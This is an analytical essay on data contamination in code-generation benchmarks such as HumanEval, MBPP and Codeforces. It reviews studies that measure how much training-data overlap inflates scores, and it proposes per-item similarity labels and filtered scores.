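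The cross-model check also assumes that the two models find the same problems difficult, which may not hold for model families with such different training data. A cleaner test would be to remove the matching files, retrain the model and compare it with the original. The team acknowledged this but could not afford the computing power.

### Problems published before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developer stopped collecting training data. Problems published later should be new to the model, so comparing its scores on problems from before and after the cutoff is a natural experiment that works even when the training data is secret. Informal versions of this test circulated as soon as GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That month, Horace He posted that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none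 of ten recent ones.

A drop like that is suggestive, but contest problems could also have become harder for models over the years. In *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether models solved a problem more often when it was popular online, and whether this link disappeared for problems released after the training cutoff. They tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, which both had a cutoff of September 2021, on 6,738 Codeforces problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. They estimated each problem's popularity by counting mentions of its name or number in public GitHub repositories that referred to Codeforces.

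They measured success by the share of a problem's tests that the code passed, instead of requiring it to pass all of them. If p is the probability of passing a test, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the statistical model for each period is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{difficulty} + \beta_2 \cdot \log(\text{mentions})$$

Including the site's own difficulty rating separates the effect of popularity from that of ease, at least as far as the rating captures ease. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_2}$ is the factor by which the odds of passing change when the logarithm of mentions rises by one, so a ratio of 1 means that popularity makes no difference. The table shows the ratios for Codeforces with 95 percent confidence intervals.

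| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.045 (1.039 to 1.051) | 1.000 (0.986 to 1.014) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 1.025 (1.019 to 1.031) | 1.014 (0.998 to 1.030) |

GPT-4 did better on more popular problems from before September 2021, but not on those from afterwards. This is hard to explain by popular problems being easier in some way that the ratings miss, since that alone should have kept GPT-4 doing better on them after the cutoff. The change is much less clear for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because the interval for the later problems includes the estimate for the earlier ones. Roberts and colleagues suggest that this model may have had more exposure to newer problems during later training.

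The intervals are probably too narrow for both models. The calculation treats every test as an independent trial, but the tests for one problem tend to pass or fail together, since a wrong algorithm usually fails many of them at once.

The effect of popularity is also small. If the logarithm is natural, a hundred times as many mentions would raise GPT-4's chance of passing a test from 50 to about 55 percent. But this slope measures only the benefit of additional copies. If a model can learn a solution from one copy in the training data, its scores on popular and obscure problems would rise almost equally, and the slope would leave out most of the benefit of having seen the solution.

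The same study included Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. The models had to give the final answer directly. Before the cutoff, the odds ratio for popularity was 1.478 for GPT-4, a much steeper slope than on Codeforces. After the cutoff, neither model solved any of the roughly 70 problems. Without recall, it is hard to explain how a model could correctly answer a long calculation it never ran, so this result looks more like memorization than the Codeforces one. It is also less relevant to code benchmarks, which require a working program.

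Other results in the study are harder to explain by memorization. When the researchers gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title, the problem's popularity made no difference, although they had expected the models to do better on widely copied problems. When the models had to list a Codeforces problem's tags, such as "graphs", they did worse on problems with more mentions. The researchers attribute this to people seldom copying the tags along with the problem. Difficulty still predicted failure on problems published after the cutoff, as it would for a human programmer, so the models were not relying on recall alone.

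The cutoff is also inexact, since OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of later data. Roberts and colleagues note that some unmeasured factor could affect both exposure and success. The study is good evidence that GPT-4 benefited from training on old contest problems, but it does not show how many points this added to the model's score.

### Adding duplicates to the training data

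Yang and colleagues showed experimentally that training a model on rewritten HumanEval items more than doubled its pass rate on the originals. Spiesberger and colleagues then investigated how often such duplicates occur in real training data, and whether training on them also raises scores on items that have no duplicate.

A search of Olmo 3's training data found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP item and for 75.9 percent of Codeforces problems (an appendix gives 77.5 percent, close to the 78 percent sometimes quoted). The search covered two 1 percent samples of data from the model's main training and three complete datasets from later stages. A problem counted as duplicated if even one of its roughly 500 candidate documents passed both language-model judges.

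The second judge accepted a document if it supplied a significant part of the algorithmic insight needed for the test problem. This is a much looser condition than containing the problem or its solution, so 75.9 percent is not the share of Codeforces problems that leaked. The small samples lower the figure, and the judges' false acceptances raise it. Easier problems were also more likely to have a duplicate, which makes simple comparisons of pass rates hard to interpret.

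The team measured how training on duplicates affected scores on MBPP and two logical reasoning benchmarks, but not on Codeforces. The reasoning benchmarks were MuSR, in which a model draws conclusions from stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic, which consists of logic-grid puzzles. They split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 (trained it further on a smaller dataset) using duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original items from both halves. A model that had only memorized answers would improve only on the half whose duplicates it had trained on.

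The team tested exact duplicates, which repeated the test item, and semantic duplicates. To make semantic duplicates of MBPP, Claude Opus 4.5 paraphrased each description and wrote alternative Python solutions, and the team ran the solutions against the item's tests. HumanEval, a related benchmark, served as a control because its scores should stay flat if the model has learned only about MBPP. A further run used documents that were close to MBPP items in embedding space but were not duplicates.

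| Fine-tuning data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar documents, not duplicates | | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact duplicates raised the pass rate by 16.6 points on the seen half but only 2.4 points on the unseen half, and the HumanEval score fell. This would be expected if the model mostly learned particular answers. Semantic duplicates produced a smaller gain on the seen half, 8.7 points, but also raised the pass rate on the unseen half by 7.2 points and the HumanEval score by 11.7.

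The smaller gains are uncertain. Each pass rate has a standard error of three to four points. If we treat the runs as independent samples, the 7.2-point gain on unseen items is 1.5 times the standard error of the difference, and chance could easily produce that. The 16.6-point gain is 3.5 times its standard error. An item-by-item comparison of the runs might be more precise.

On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 85 and 88 percent on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or semantic. The control benchmark, TrueDetective, did not improve. The paper calls this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that a model gets better at unseen items from the same benchmark but not at related benchmarks. But Olmo 3 scored only about 28 percent on TrueDetective, where guessing yields about 24, so the control may have been too hard for any improvement to show.

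Not all similar training data raised scores. On ZebraLogic, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the seen half of the test set and 6.5 on the unseen half, but semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Accuracy on the ZebraLogic control stayed flat, but the control consists of science questions and is not closely related to the puzzles. Fine-tuning on similar but non-duplicate documents had little effect on MuSR and MBPP and lowered ZebraLogic accuracy from 36.9 to 22.9 percent. Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of the ZebraLogic test set, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

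These experiments exposed the model to far more duplicates than it would normally encounter, so the team ran another at an estimated natural rate. About 40 percent of the documents sampled from the 0.1 percent closest to an MBPP item were duplicates, which implies about 4 duplicates per item in every 10,000 documents. To match that rate, the researchers made four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items and put all 500 into a training set of 10,000. After ten passes through this set, Olmo 3's accuracy on unseen MuSR items was 11.4 points higher than after the same training without duplicates. For two of Alibaba's Qwen models, the differences were 9.9 and 11.4 points.

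Olmo 3's result is less reliable than the others. After five passes, the models with and without duplicates did not differ on unseen items, and part of the later gap appeared because the model without duplicates got worse, falling from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. It is also doubtful that the duplication rate was natural. MuSR has no duplicates in Olmo 3's data, so Olmo 3 used the rate from MBPP, whose simple exercises are among the most often repeated tasks in programming. The paper's appendix also reports only tens to a hundred duplicates per MBPP item among some 350 million texts, or less than one in a million. That count presumably covers only the documents the judge examined, but it shows how much the estimate of 4 in 10,000 depends on extrapolation.

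Another experiment removed similar examples instead of adding them. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) presents PriCoder, a method that uses synthetic examples to teach a model to write code with a private software library. To test whether PriCoder's gains came from examples that resembled the test items, the researchers deleted the 5 percent with the most similar task descriptions or solutions, along with every example that used exactly the same set of library functions as a test item. For comparison, they deleted examples at random. With one model, DeepSeek-6.7B, they repeated this at several training-set sizes, and the two kinds of deletion led to nearly identical scores each time.

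This result agrees with what Spiesberger and colleagues found for similar non-duplicates. The closest 5 percent of a training set may include no duplicates, in which case removing it takes away no examples of special value. The remaining examples still covered the same library, so the result does not mean that the model could do without relevant training data. But it is a good reason not to treat high embedding similarity as proof of an inflated score.

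### The argument for discounting familiar items

An item is familiar here if its similarity to its closest match in the training data exceeds some threshold. The argument for giving familiar items less weight, or none, rests on three claims, each open to challenge: a benchmark score should predict how well a model will do on tasks it has not seen, familiar items raise the score above that level, and the excess does not reflect a skill that would benefit the user.

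The objection to the premise about unseen tasks is that users' own tasks also resemble public code. Someone who asks a model to flatten a nested list or validate an email address wants something that thousands of programmers have written before, and does not care whether the model works out the code or reproduces it from training data. Spiesberger and colleagues themselves raise the broader objection that developers may aim to cover all common tasks in training, which would make generalization to unfamiliar ones matter less. They accept this, but reply that anyone who relies on the argument should say so openly, and that interpolating between known examples may not fully substitute for handling new ones.

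How much this matters depends on the user. Let f be the share of familiar items in the benchmark and g the share of familiar tasks in the user's work. If the model passes familiar tasks at rate $p_F$ and new ones at rate $p_N$ in both settings, the benchmark overstates its usefulness by

$$(f-g)(p_F-p_N)$$

For StarCoderBase on MBPP, f, the share of seen items, is 0.208, and the pass rates are 71.2 percent for seen items and 33.8 percent for the others. For a user whose tasks are all new, the full score of 41.6 percent is about eight points too high. If a fifth of the user's tasks are familiar, it is about right, and if two-fifths are, it is about seven points too low. A company with an unusual private codebase should therefore read the score differently from a student doing textbook exercises. Reporting the two pass rates separately would let each estimate a score for their own mix of tasks.

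The objection is weaker for repository fixes. Users usually ask a model to fix bugs that nobody has fixed yet, whereas the fixes in SWE-bench were public before the benchmark existed. Familiarity with Django also helps a model fix users' Django bugs, but it will rarely have seen the exact patch they need.

The gap between $p_F$ and $p_N$ does not by itself show that familiar items inflate the score, because it combines the effect of exposure with any difference in difficulty. Only the effect of exposure is a reason to discount familiar items. If they are just easier, discounting them makes the benchmark harder without correcting anything. The Codeforces duplicates show that this is a real concern. On MBPP, however, the check by Riddell and colleagues suggests that the familiar items are not easier. StarCoderBase did 37 points better on the items it had seen, while CodeGen-NL did 10 points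 worse on the same items. Exposure would then account for more than the whole gap. For HumanEval, the two explanations have not been separated.

Even if exposure to solutions raises the average score, a model may not recall the answer to a particular item. StarCoderBase failed 30 of the 104 MBPP items whose solutions it had supposedly seen. One of them asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, down to zero. The reference solution occurred at least ten times in the training data, under the same function name, but the model wrote a loop that adds up every number below n. Another item asks for the closest smaller number than n. The reference solution returns n − 1, but the model rounded down to a multiple of ten. It had seen the correct line of code many times, but code that subtracts one is very common, and nothing connected that line to this description.

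Discounting every familiar item also discounts successes that didn't depend on exposure. StarCoderBase solved 74 of the 104 familiar items. If it had passed them at the same rate as the others, it would still have solved about 35, but the similarity score can't identify which ones. This matters less for estimating an average effect than for judging any one answer.

The MBPP experiment gives mixed evidence on whether the excess is a useful skill. Exact duplicates produced gains that barely extended to unseen items, and a memorized answer to someone else's exercise doesn't help a user. Semantic duplicates produced gains that apparently extended to HumanEval, a separately written benchmark. That looks like ordinary learning from varied examples, at least for short Python functions. "Shallow" therefore fits the results for the study's other two benchmarks but not for MBPP, the only one of the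 three about code. Spiesberger and colleagues report this exception and describe the jump on HumanEval as surprising.

The case for discounting scores is therefore much stronger when the training data contains exact copies of an answer than when it contains documents that share the answer's algorithm. It is also best established for short functions. None of these experiments measured repository fixes, whose answers are longer and more distinctive but have far fewer independent versions to learn from.

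### Benchmark gains and progress on open problems

Spiesberger and colleagues also hypothesize that scores on reasoning benchmarks have risen partly because growing training datasets contain more semantic duplicates. The mechanism is plausible, but they searched only one model's training data. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring overlap for successive generations of models and checking whether scores rose fastest where overlap rose fastest.

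AI systems have also produced results that they cannot have recalled from training data, because the results did not exist before. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. It also released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, meaning an efficient one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts says these results solve the two big open problems in optimization.

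Results like these rule out the view that language models seem capable only because they have seen the answers, but duplicates could still add several points to a particular score. A famous proof shows that a system can do something at least once, often with a great deal of computation, whereas a pass rate is supposed to estimate how often a model succeeds at ordinary tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against using their work to debunk the abilities of language models. They consider benchmark gains partly shallow but not illusory.

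## Labelling each benchmark item with its similarity to known data

Under the labeling proposal, each benchmark item has a record of its similarity score against a named reference corpus and the location of its closest match. Because the record does not depend on any particular model, one team can compile it and others can combine it with results from any model, old or new.

### A sample record

Riddell and colleagues published enough detail about one MBPP item to fill in most of a record like this. The item asks for the sum n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) and so on, and StarCoderBase failed it even though its training data contained many copies of the solution. The entries in italics are invented.

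| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | MBPP test set, sum of n + (n − 2) + (n − 4) … |
| Reference corpus | StarCoderData, Python files |
| Snapshot | public GitHub repositories, 2015 to 2022 |
| Part compared | reference solution |
| Measure | larger of the text and syntax scores, 0 to 100 |
| Highest score | 100 |
| Mean of the ten highest | 100 |
| Closest match | *repository, file, version and line numbers* |
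| Kind of match | exact |
| Labeler | *two programmers, who agreed* |

The highest score shows whether the corpus contains a close match, and the mean of the ten highest shows whether it contains many. Here the mean must be 100, because the search found at least ten perfect matches. An item with a highest score of 100 but a mean of 65 would have one copy or false match in the corpus and little else similar to it.

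The kind of match needs its own field because code can get a perfect similarity score without solving the same problem. Riddell and colleagues list 17 MBPP items with ten or more perfect matches in StarCoderData and print one match for each. At least three of the printed matches compute something different from what the MBPP task requires, and a programmer would notice the difference in seconds.

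Existing studies offer several sets of categories for this field. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) uses three types of code clone to check whether models reproduce reference solutions. A type 1 clone differs from the original only in layout, whitespace and comments, so it corresponds to "exact" in the sample record. A type 2 clone may also differ in names, literal values and data types, so "equivalent" would suit it. In a type 3 clone, statements have been added, deleted or changed, so "partial" is the safer label.

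Clone types do not cover a document that solves the same task by a different method. For these cases, Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model compare the tasks and choose among "exact", "equivalent", "subset", "superset" and "unrelated", giving its confidence and a written reason. They defined duplicates broadly, but if a record includes the category and not just a yes or no, readers who prefer a stricter definition can apply it without repeating the search.

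Much of the information for such records already exists. Riddell and colleagues released their match files, which contain the text and syntax scores of the 500 closest programs for each item, according to the accompanying page, Yale NLP's *code-llm-contamination*. Anyone can compute the highest score and the mean of the top ten from these. The files don't include the kind of match, which someone would have to judge for each pair.

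### Uses of item labels

Similarity labels let readers set their own threshold for excluding items, whereas a warning that a benchmark is contaminated covers every item equally. In StarCoderData, 18.9 percent of HumanEval items have a perfect match, 39.6 percent have a match with a similarity score above 90, and 63.4 percent have one above 80. A reader who wants to exclude only copies would therefore drop far fewer items than one who wants to exclude anything strongly similar.

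Readers can also plot the pass rate against similarity instead of choosing a threshold. A steady rise would suggest that even moderate similarity is associated with success, while a jump at the highest similarities would point to copies. The plot should show how many items each point represents. In Riddell and colleagues' plots, some models' pass rates fell to zero on items with ten or more perfect matches, which the team attributed to the small number of such items. Only three MBPP items have that many matches in the Pile.

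Links to the matches also show where the duplicates came from. Zhou and colleagues found duplicates for 508 of the 912 items in BigCloneBench, a benchmark for recognizing copied Java code, and 504 of these came from a single repository. A developer who left that repository out of the training data could disregard nearly all of those labels. The team also traced the complete exposure of QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with one faulty line each, to a copy of the whole benchmark on GitHub.

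Labels made today can also be applied to old results, but only if someone recorded which items each model passed, not just the average score.

### Labels in question answering

Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) did such a reanalysis for question answering in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*. They labeled the test questions in three popular datasets of factual questions, each split at random into a training part and a test part. A simple program that checked for repeated answers found that between 57.9 and 71.7 percent of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in the training part.

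People had to identify the repeated questions, because a program would have missed some paraphrases and accepted some false ones. Three annotators labeled 1,000 questions from each test set, comparing each one with up to 50 training questions that had similar answers. On a sample of 100 questions that two people labeled, they agreed on 93 percent (a kappa of 0.85). Between 27.5 and 33.6 percent of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training set. Of 100 repeated questions that the team examined, 81 differed from the training version by only a word or two.

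Lewis and colleagues then obtained the stored answers of published models from their developers and scored the answers separately for each label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on one dataset, Natural Questions.

| System | All questions | Repeated question | Repeated answer only | Neither repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| RAG | 44.5 | 70.7 | 34.9 | 24.8 |
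| T5-11B | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Lookup program | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

FiD and RAG search Wikipedia before they answer, while T5-11B and BART rely on what they learned in training. The lookup program finds the most similar training question and copies its answer. BART's overall score is about the same as the lookup program's because BART was almost never right when the answer was new, which only the labels show. They also show that T5-11B beat RAG on repeated questions but got fewer than half as many right as RAG did when both the question and the answer were new.

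Some of the drop probably occurs because the questions without overlap are harder. Lewis and colleagues note that common answers, such as countries, occur less often among these questions, so a model that does well on common answers may do worse on them for that reason alone. Differences in difficulty also complicate comparisons of similar and dissimilar code items, even when the items are labelled.

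The question-answering labels certainly applied to every trained model in the study, because the team compared each test set with its own training split, and those models had all learned from that split. Most code labels lack this certainty.

### LessLeak-Bench

Zhou and colleagues produced the largest set of such labels for code when they compared 83 software benchmarks with StarCoder's training data. Two annotators independently assigned each flagged pair to one of four categories: unrelated, related but not duplicates, semantically equivalent, or exact copies. A third settled disagreements, which were rare (the average kappa was 0.94). The share of duplicated items was zero in 26 of the 33 code-generation benchmarks, 10.6 percent in SWE-bench Verified, and 100 percent in QuixBugs.

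The study's averages, which weight every benchmark equally regardless of size, are 4.8 percent for Python, 2.8 percent for Java and 0.7 percent for C and C++. The 40 items of QuixBugs account for more than half of the Python average, which would be about 2 percent without them. Labels also let readers check the totals. The paper reports the 108 duplicated items in APPS as 10.8 percent of the benchmark, but APPS has 10,000 items, so the share should be 1.1 percent unless the team searched only a tenth of them.

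The team then used the labels to compare StarCoder's results on duplicated and other problems in the APPS test set. The 7-billion-parameter model passed 4.4 percent of the duplicated problems on the first attempt and 0.9 percent of the others. The first rate is about five times the second, but it represents fewer than five problems, because at most 108 were duplicated. The comparison also does not separate APPS's three difficulty levels, so the duplicated problems may have been easier.

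The team released cleaned versions of all 83 benchmarks under the name LessLeak-Bench and recommends them for future studies. Cleaned benchmarks are simpler to use than labeled ones because they run exactly like the originals. But deleting items fixes one corpus, measure and threshold for everyone. Someone testing a model that never trained on StarCoder's data loses items for no benefit, and someone who wants to exclude looser matches has to start again. Labels would let both make their own cleaned version.

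### Labels for a public corpus and labels for one model

A label made against a public corpus may be wrong about a particular model's exposure. Riddell and colleagues searched two corpora, the Pile and StarCoderData, and their results show how large the error can be. For a model trained on the Pile, labels from StarCoderData would have missed 16 of the 18 MBPP items with a perfect match in the Pile and wrongly flagged 102 others. On HumanEval, they would have missed only 4 of the 20 items with a perfect match.

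When a model's training data is secret, Zhou and colleagues advise checking against the largest open corpus available, which they say reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. They also extend their findings to other models. This is sound for WizardCoder, whose developers started from StarCoder, but less convincing for DeepSeek-Coder, whose developers only filtered their GitHub data in a similar way.

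For a closed model, an item's similarity score can be too high or too low. The developer may have removed the documents that give the item a high score, or added material that no public corpus contains. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that developers now often generate rephrased training data, so closed corpora may well contain more semantic duplicates than open ones. A high score still shows that the answer was available to anyone collecting public code, but a low score is weaker evidence because it shows only that one corpus lacks a match.

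A developer could avoid the mismatch by comparing the items with the model's actual training data, including the smaller datasets from later stages of training. These labels would be much better evidence of exposure. But outsiders cannot check them if the data is secret, and the developer has to make new ones whenever the data changes. They are also awkward for comparing models. If two companies each label HumanEval against their own data, they will mark different items, and the two "unfamiliar" groups may differ in difficulty.

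Labels based on a public corpus divide the benchmark the same way for every model. Riddell and colleagues' best evidence depended on this, because it let them check how CodeGen-NL did on the items in StarCoderBase's training data. Open models such as Olmo 3 don't require a choice between a public corpus and the model's own training data, because the two are the same. For other models, each item could have several records, one for each corpus, and developers could add records for their own training data.

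### Searching a corpus of web size

To label items against a large corpus, a team needs an index, a data structure that lets a program find a phrase without reading the whole corpus. One common kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Sorting puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search. The list takes up much more space than the text. Earlier search systems for training data had indexes between 2 and 29 times the size of the corpus.

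In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 0.44 times the size of the text by using the FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. Their index keeps only one in every 32 entries of the sorted list, along with a compressed rearrangement of the text from which a program can work out the missing entries. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single machine with 128 virtual processors. The index takes up 20 terabytes, while the original infini-gram system, whose indexes are about six times the size of the text, would have needed about 270 terabytes.

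Counting how often a short phrase occurs takes less than half a second, and a 1,000-character passage takes up to 25 seconds. The team offers public access to the index, so other labelers can search these corpora without building their own. The full archive of Common Crawl, an organization that regularly copies much of the public web, is about 20 times larger. Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing it would take 1,200 machine-days.

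The index finds only exact, case-sensitive matches. To allow for small changes, the team cut each benchmark question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at every word, and calculated the share of pieces that occur somewhere in the corpus:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{pieces found at least once}}{\text{all pieces}}$$

An item is "dirty" if η is at least 80 percent, "suspicious" if it is between 20 and 80 percent, and "clean" if it is below 20 percent. The pieces can come from different documents, so η is a looser measure than a similarity score for one match.

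This test found few dirty items in code benchmarks. In a Common Crawl snapshot from January 2025, 1 percent of MBPP items were dirty, as were 0.2 percent of SWE-bench items and none in HumanEval or LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. But the test searched only for the questions. It would miss a GitHub file that contains a solution without its description, and such files produced most of the matches that Riddell and colleagues found. A question can also appear without its answer, as it did for 30 percent of the dirty items in that snapshot across all 24 benchmarks in the study. A similarity record should therefore always state which part of the item the search covered.

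### How labels age

People keep posting code, so an accurate label can go out of date. Infini-gram mini's *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, a public table based on the same method, lists the share of dirty items in each benchmark for a series of Common Crawl snapshots. The figures for code hardly change. HumanEval alternates between 0 and 0.6 percent (one item), and MBPP stays between 1.0 and 1.8 percent in the 2025 snapshots.

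For other benchmarks, the share changes sharply between snapshots. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, it was 0.7 percent in one snapshot, 74.2 percent in the next and 7.3 percent in the one after. MGSM, a set of translated GSM8K problems, jumped to 72.8 percent in the same snapshot as GSM8K. The most likely explanation is that this crawl included a few pages that reproduce most of the benchmark.

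The later drop doesn't mean the problems became novel again, because a developer who trains on several snapshots gets the contents of all of them. The reference corpus for a set of labels should therefore be cumulative. Adding documents can then raise an item's highest score, or the mean of its ten highest, but can't lower either. If the measure has not changed, an old label still gives a minimum for the enlarged corpus, and updating it requires searching only the new documents. A label without a snapshot date is much less useful, because nobody can tell which documents the search covered.

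### Errors by language-model labelers

Language models can label far more pairs than people can, but their errors matter more when true duplicates are rare. Spiesberger and colleagues used labels from one of Google's Gemini models to train a smaller model to classify MBPP pairs. On 560 further pairs, a quarter of them duplicates, 97.7 percent of the pairs that it marked as duplicates were correct, apparently as judged by Gemini's labels and not by people's. The published figures imply that it found r = 89 percent of the duplicates and wrongly accepted about f = 0.7 percent of the other pairs. If a share π of all pairs are duplicates, the precision of its labels is

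$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

At π = 0.25 this gives the published 97.7 percent. At π = 0.09, the share in the classifier's training data, precision would be about 93 percent, and at π = 0.01 only about 56 percent. These estimates are rough because they depend on three wrong acceptances. Still, they show why accuracy on a test set rich in duplicates is weak evidence of how accurate the labels from a deep search are, since most candidates in such a search are unrelated.

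Labelers can make mistakes easier for others to find and correct by recording which model judged each pair, along with its confidence and stated reason. People should also check the matches that determine an item's label, which is feasible for a benchmark of ordinary size. Siddiq and colleagues took about 650 hours to examine 3,566 benchmark prompts for quality problems, or about 11 minutes per prompt. At that pace, checking the closest match for each of MBPP's 500 test items would take about 90 hours, and most of the pairs are short enough to check faster.

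### Keeping the labels from spreading the answers

Publishing the matches could add to the exposure they are meant to measure. Xu and colleagues traced some contaminated items to papers and blogs that quoted them as examples. One question, about what a red-tailed hawk is likely to hunt, appears in the Pile with its answer because a research paper discussed it.

A file of similarity records could do more harm than another copy of a solution, because it links the solution to the task. StarCoderBase apparently lacked that link when it failed the item that only required subtracting one.

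Publishing the matched text and links for MBPP would do little harm, since its public files already pair each description with a solution. For withheld items, such as those in SWE-Bench Pro that Scale AI keeps private, the benchmark's makers could publish the similarity scores and the kind of match but leave out the text and the link. Outsiders then could not verify the labels, so the makers might let a few independent researchers see the full records. Canary strings in the public files would help developers who want to exclude those files from training data.

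### Who could maintain the labels

Benchmark makers are the obvious people to label the items first, because they know the items best and nobody else can label the ones they withhold. But they have an interest in making their benchmark look novel, so they should publish their search code and let others repeat the search wherever the items are public.

Keeping the labels current is a separate job that suits a group already running an index. Zhou and colleagues consider it impractical for one research group to check every software benchmark, and they call on others to extend their work. Infini-gram mini comes closest to a shared service, since anyone can submit a benchmark for checking. It publishes one rate per benchmark rather than a label for each item, but it has to compute η for every item to get that rate, so releasing those values would take little extra work. Finding time for regular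 updates may be harder; the newest snapshot in its table is from June 2025.

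## Scores on items that pass a similarity filter

Once a benchmark's items have similarity labels, an evaluator can leave out the items above some threshold and compute the pass rate on the rest. This is the filtered score, and the second proposal is to publish it next to the full score. Let $s_i$ be the similarity score of item i, $y_i$ the model's result on it (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and τ the threshold. If K is the set of items with $s_i \le \tau$, the filtered score is

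$$S_\tau = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i \in K} y_i$$

A lower τ makes the filter stricter.

The drop from the full score S to the filtered score depends on the share of items removed, r, and on how much better the model did on the removed items than on the kept ones:

$$S - S_\tau = r\,(p_{\text{removed}} - p_{\text{kept}})$$

If a filter removes 2 percent of the items, the score cannot fall by more than two points, even if the model copied all of those answers. A filtered score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator also states how many items the filter removed.

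The practice came to code from general language benchmarks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3 on a "clean" subset of each benchmark, made by removing the items that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Most scores hardly changed, but the paper warned that the clean items might be easier than the rest, which could hide an effect of memorization. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used a similar comparison to estimate how many points the matching items had added to each score. It gave no estimate for HumanEval or MBPP because the search for shared 8-grams flagged too much of both benchmarks.

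### StarCoderBase under three filters

Riddell and colleagues calculated filtered scores for code at three thresholds, using the larger of the text and syntax similarity scores for each item's closest match. They filtered each model's results against the corpus that model was trained on.

| Model and benchmark | All items | Without perfect matches | Without scores above 90 | Without scores above 80 |
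|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 15.5B, HumanEval | 30.5% | 22.6% | 15.2% | 20.0% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B, HumanEval | 14.6% | 8.3% | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 12B, HumanEval | 9.8% | 4.2% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B, MBPP | 41.6% | 33.8% | 32.5% | 29.7% |
| CodeGen-NL 16B, MBPP | 19.6% | 18.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
| Pythia 12B, MBPP | 17.8% | 17.0% | 16.6% | 15.8% |

The paper reports the drops as percentages of the original score, so StarCoderBase's first drop on HumanEval, which is 7.9 percentage points, appears as 25.9 percent.

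Five of the six scores fall each time the filter tightens. StarCoderBase's HumanEval score falls twice and then rises from 15.2 to 20.0 percent. The number of items used to calculate each percentage helps explain the rise. HumanEval has 164 items, so a pass rate of 30.5 percent means 50 passes, and the other counts follow in the same way. The standard error of a pass rate p on n items is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is how much the rate would typically vary between random samples of similar items.

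| Items kept | Number | Passed | Pass rate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 164 | 50 | 30.5% | 3.6 |
| Without perfect matches | 133 | 30 | 22.6% | 3.6 |
| Score of 90 or lower | 99 | 15 | 15.2% | 3.6 |
| Score of 80 or lower | 60 | 12 | 20.0% | 5.2 |

Subtracting each row from the one above it gives the pass rate within each band of similarity. The same calculation works for MBPP, but the published percentages for its two middle bands don't quite agree, so those counts may be off by one.

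| Closest match | HumanEval items passed | MBPP items passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 of 31 (65%) | 74 of 104 (71%) |
| Above 90 but below 100 | 15 of 34 (44%) | 24 of 57 (42%) |
| Above 80, up to 90 | 3 of 39 (8%) | 37 of 93 (40%) |
| 80 or lower | 12 of 60 (20%) | 73 of 246 (30%) |

StarCoderBase solved 3 of the 39 HumanEval items with similarity scores between 80 and 90, a lower rate than on the items least like its training data. Removing those 39 items raised its benchmark score. The items may have been unusually hard, or the result may be luck. If similarity made no difference among the 99 items in these two groups, a gap at least this large would still occur about 15 percent of the time. On MBPP, which has many more items, StarCoderBase did better in the 80-to-90 band than below it. The HumanEval result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of moderate similarity, but it shows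 that a stricter filter doesn't always lower the score.

The score also depends heavily on the choice of threshold. Removing only perfect matches gives StarCoderBase a score of 22.6 percent, while a threshold of 90 gives 15.2 percent. Both thresholds are reasonable, so someone could choose the one that produces the result they want. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing the threshold before they see any results, or by publishing the score at every threshold along with the number of items left.

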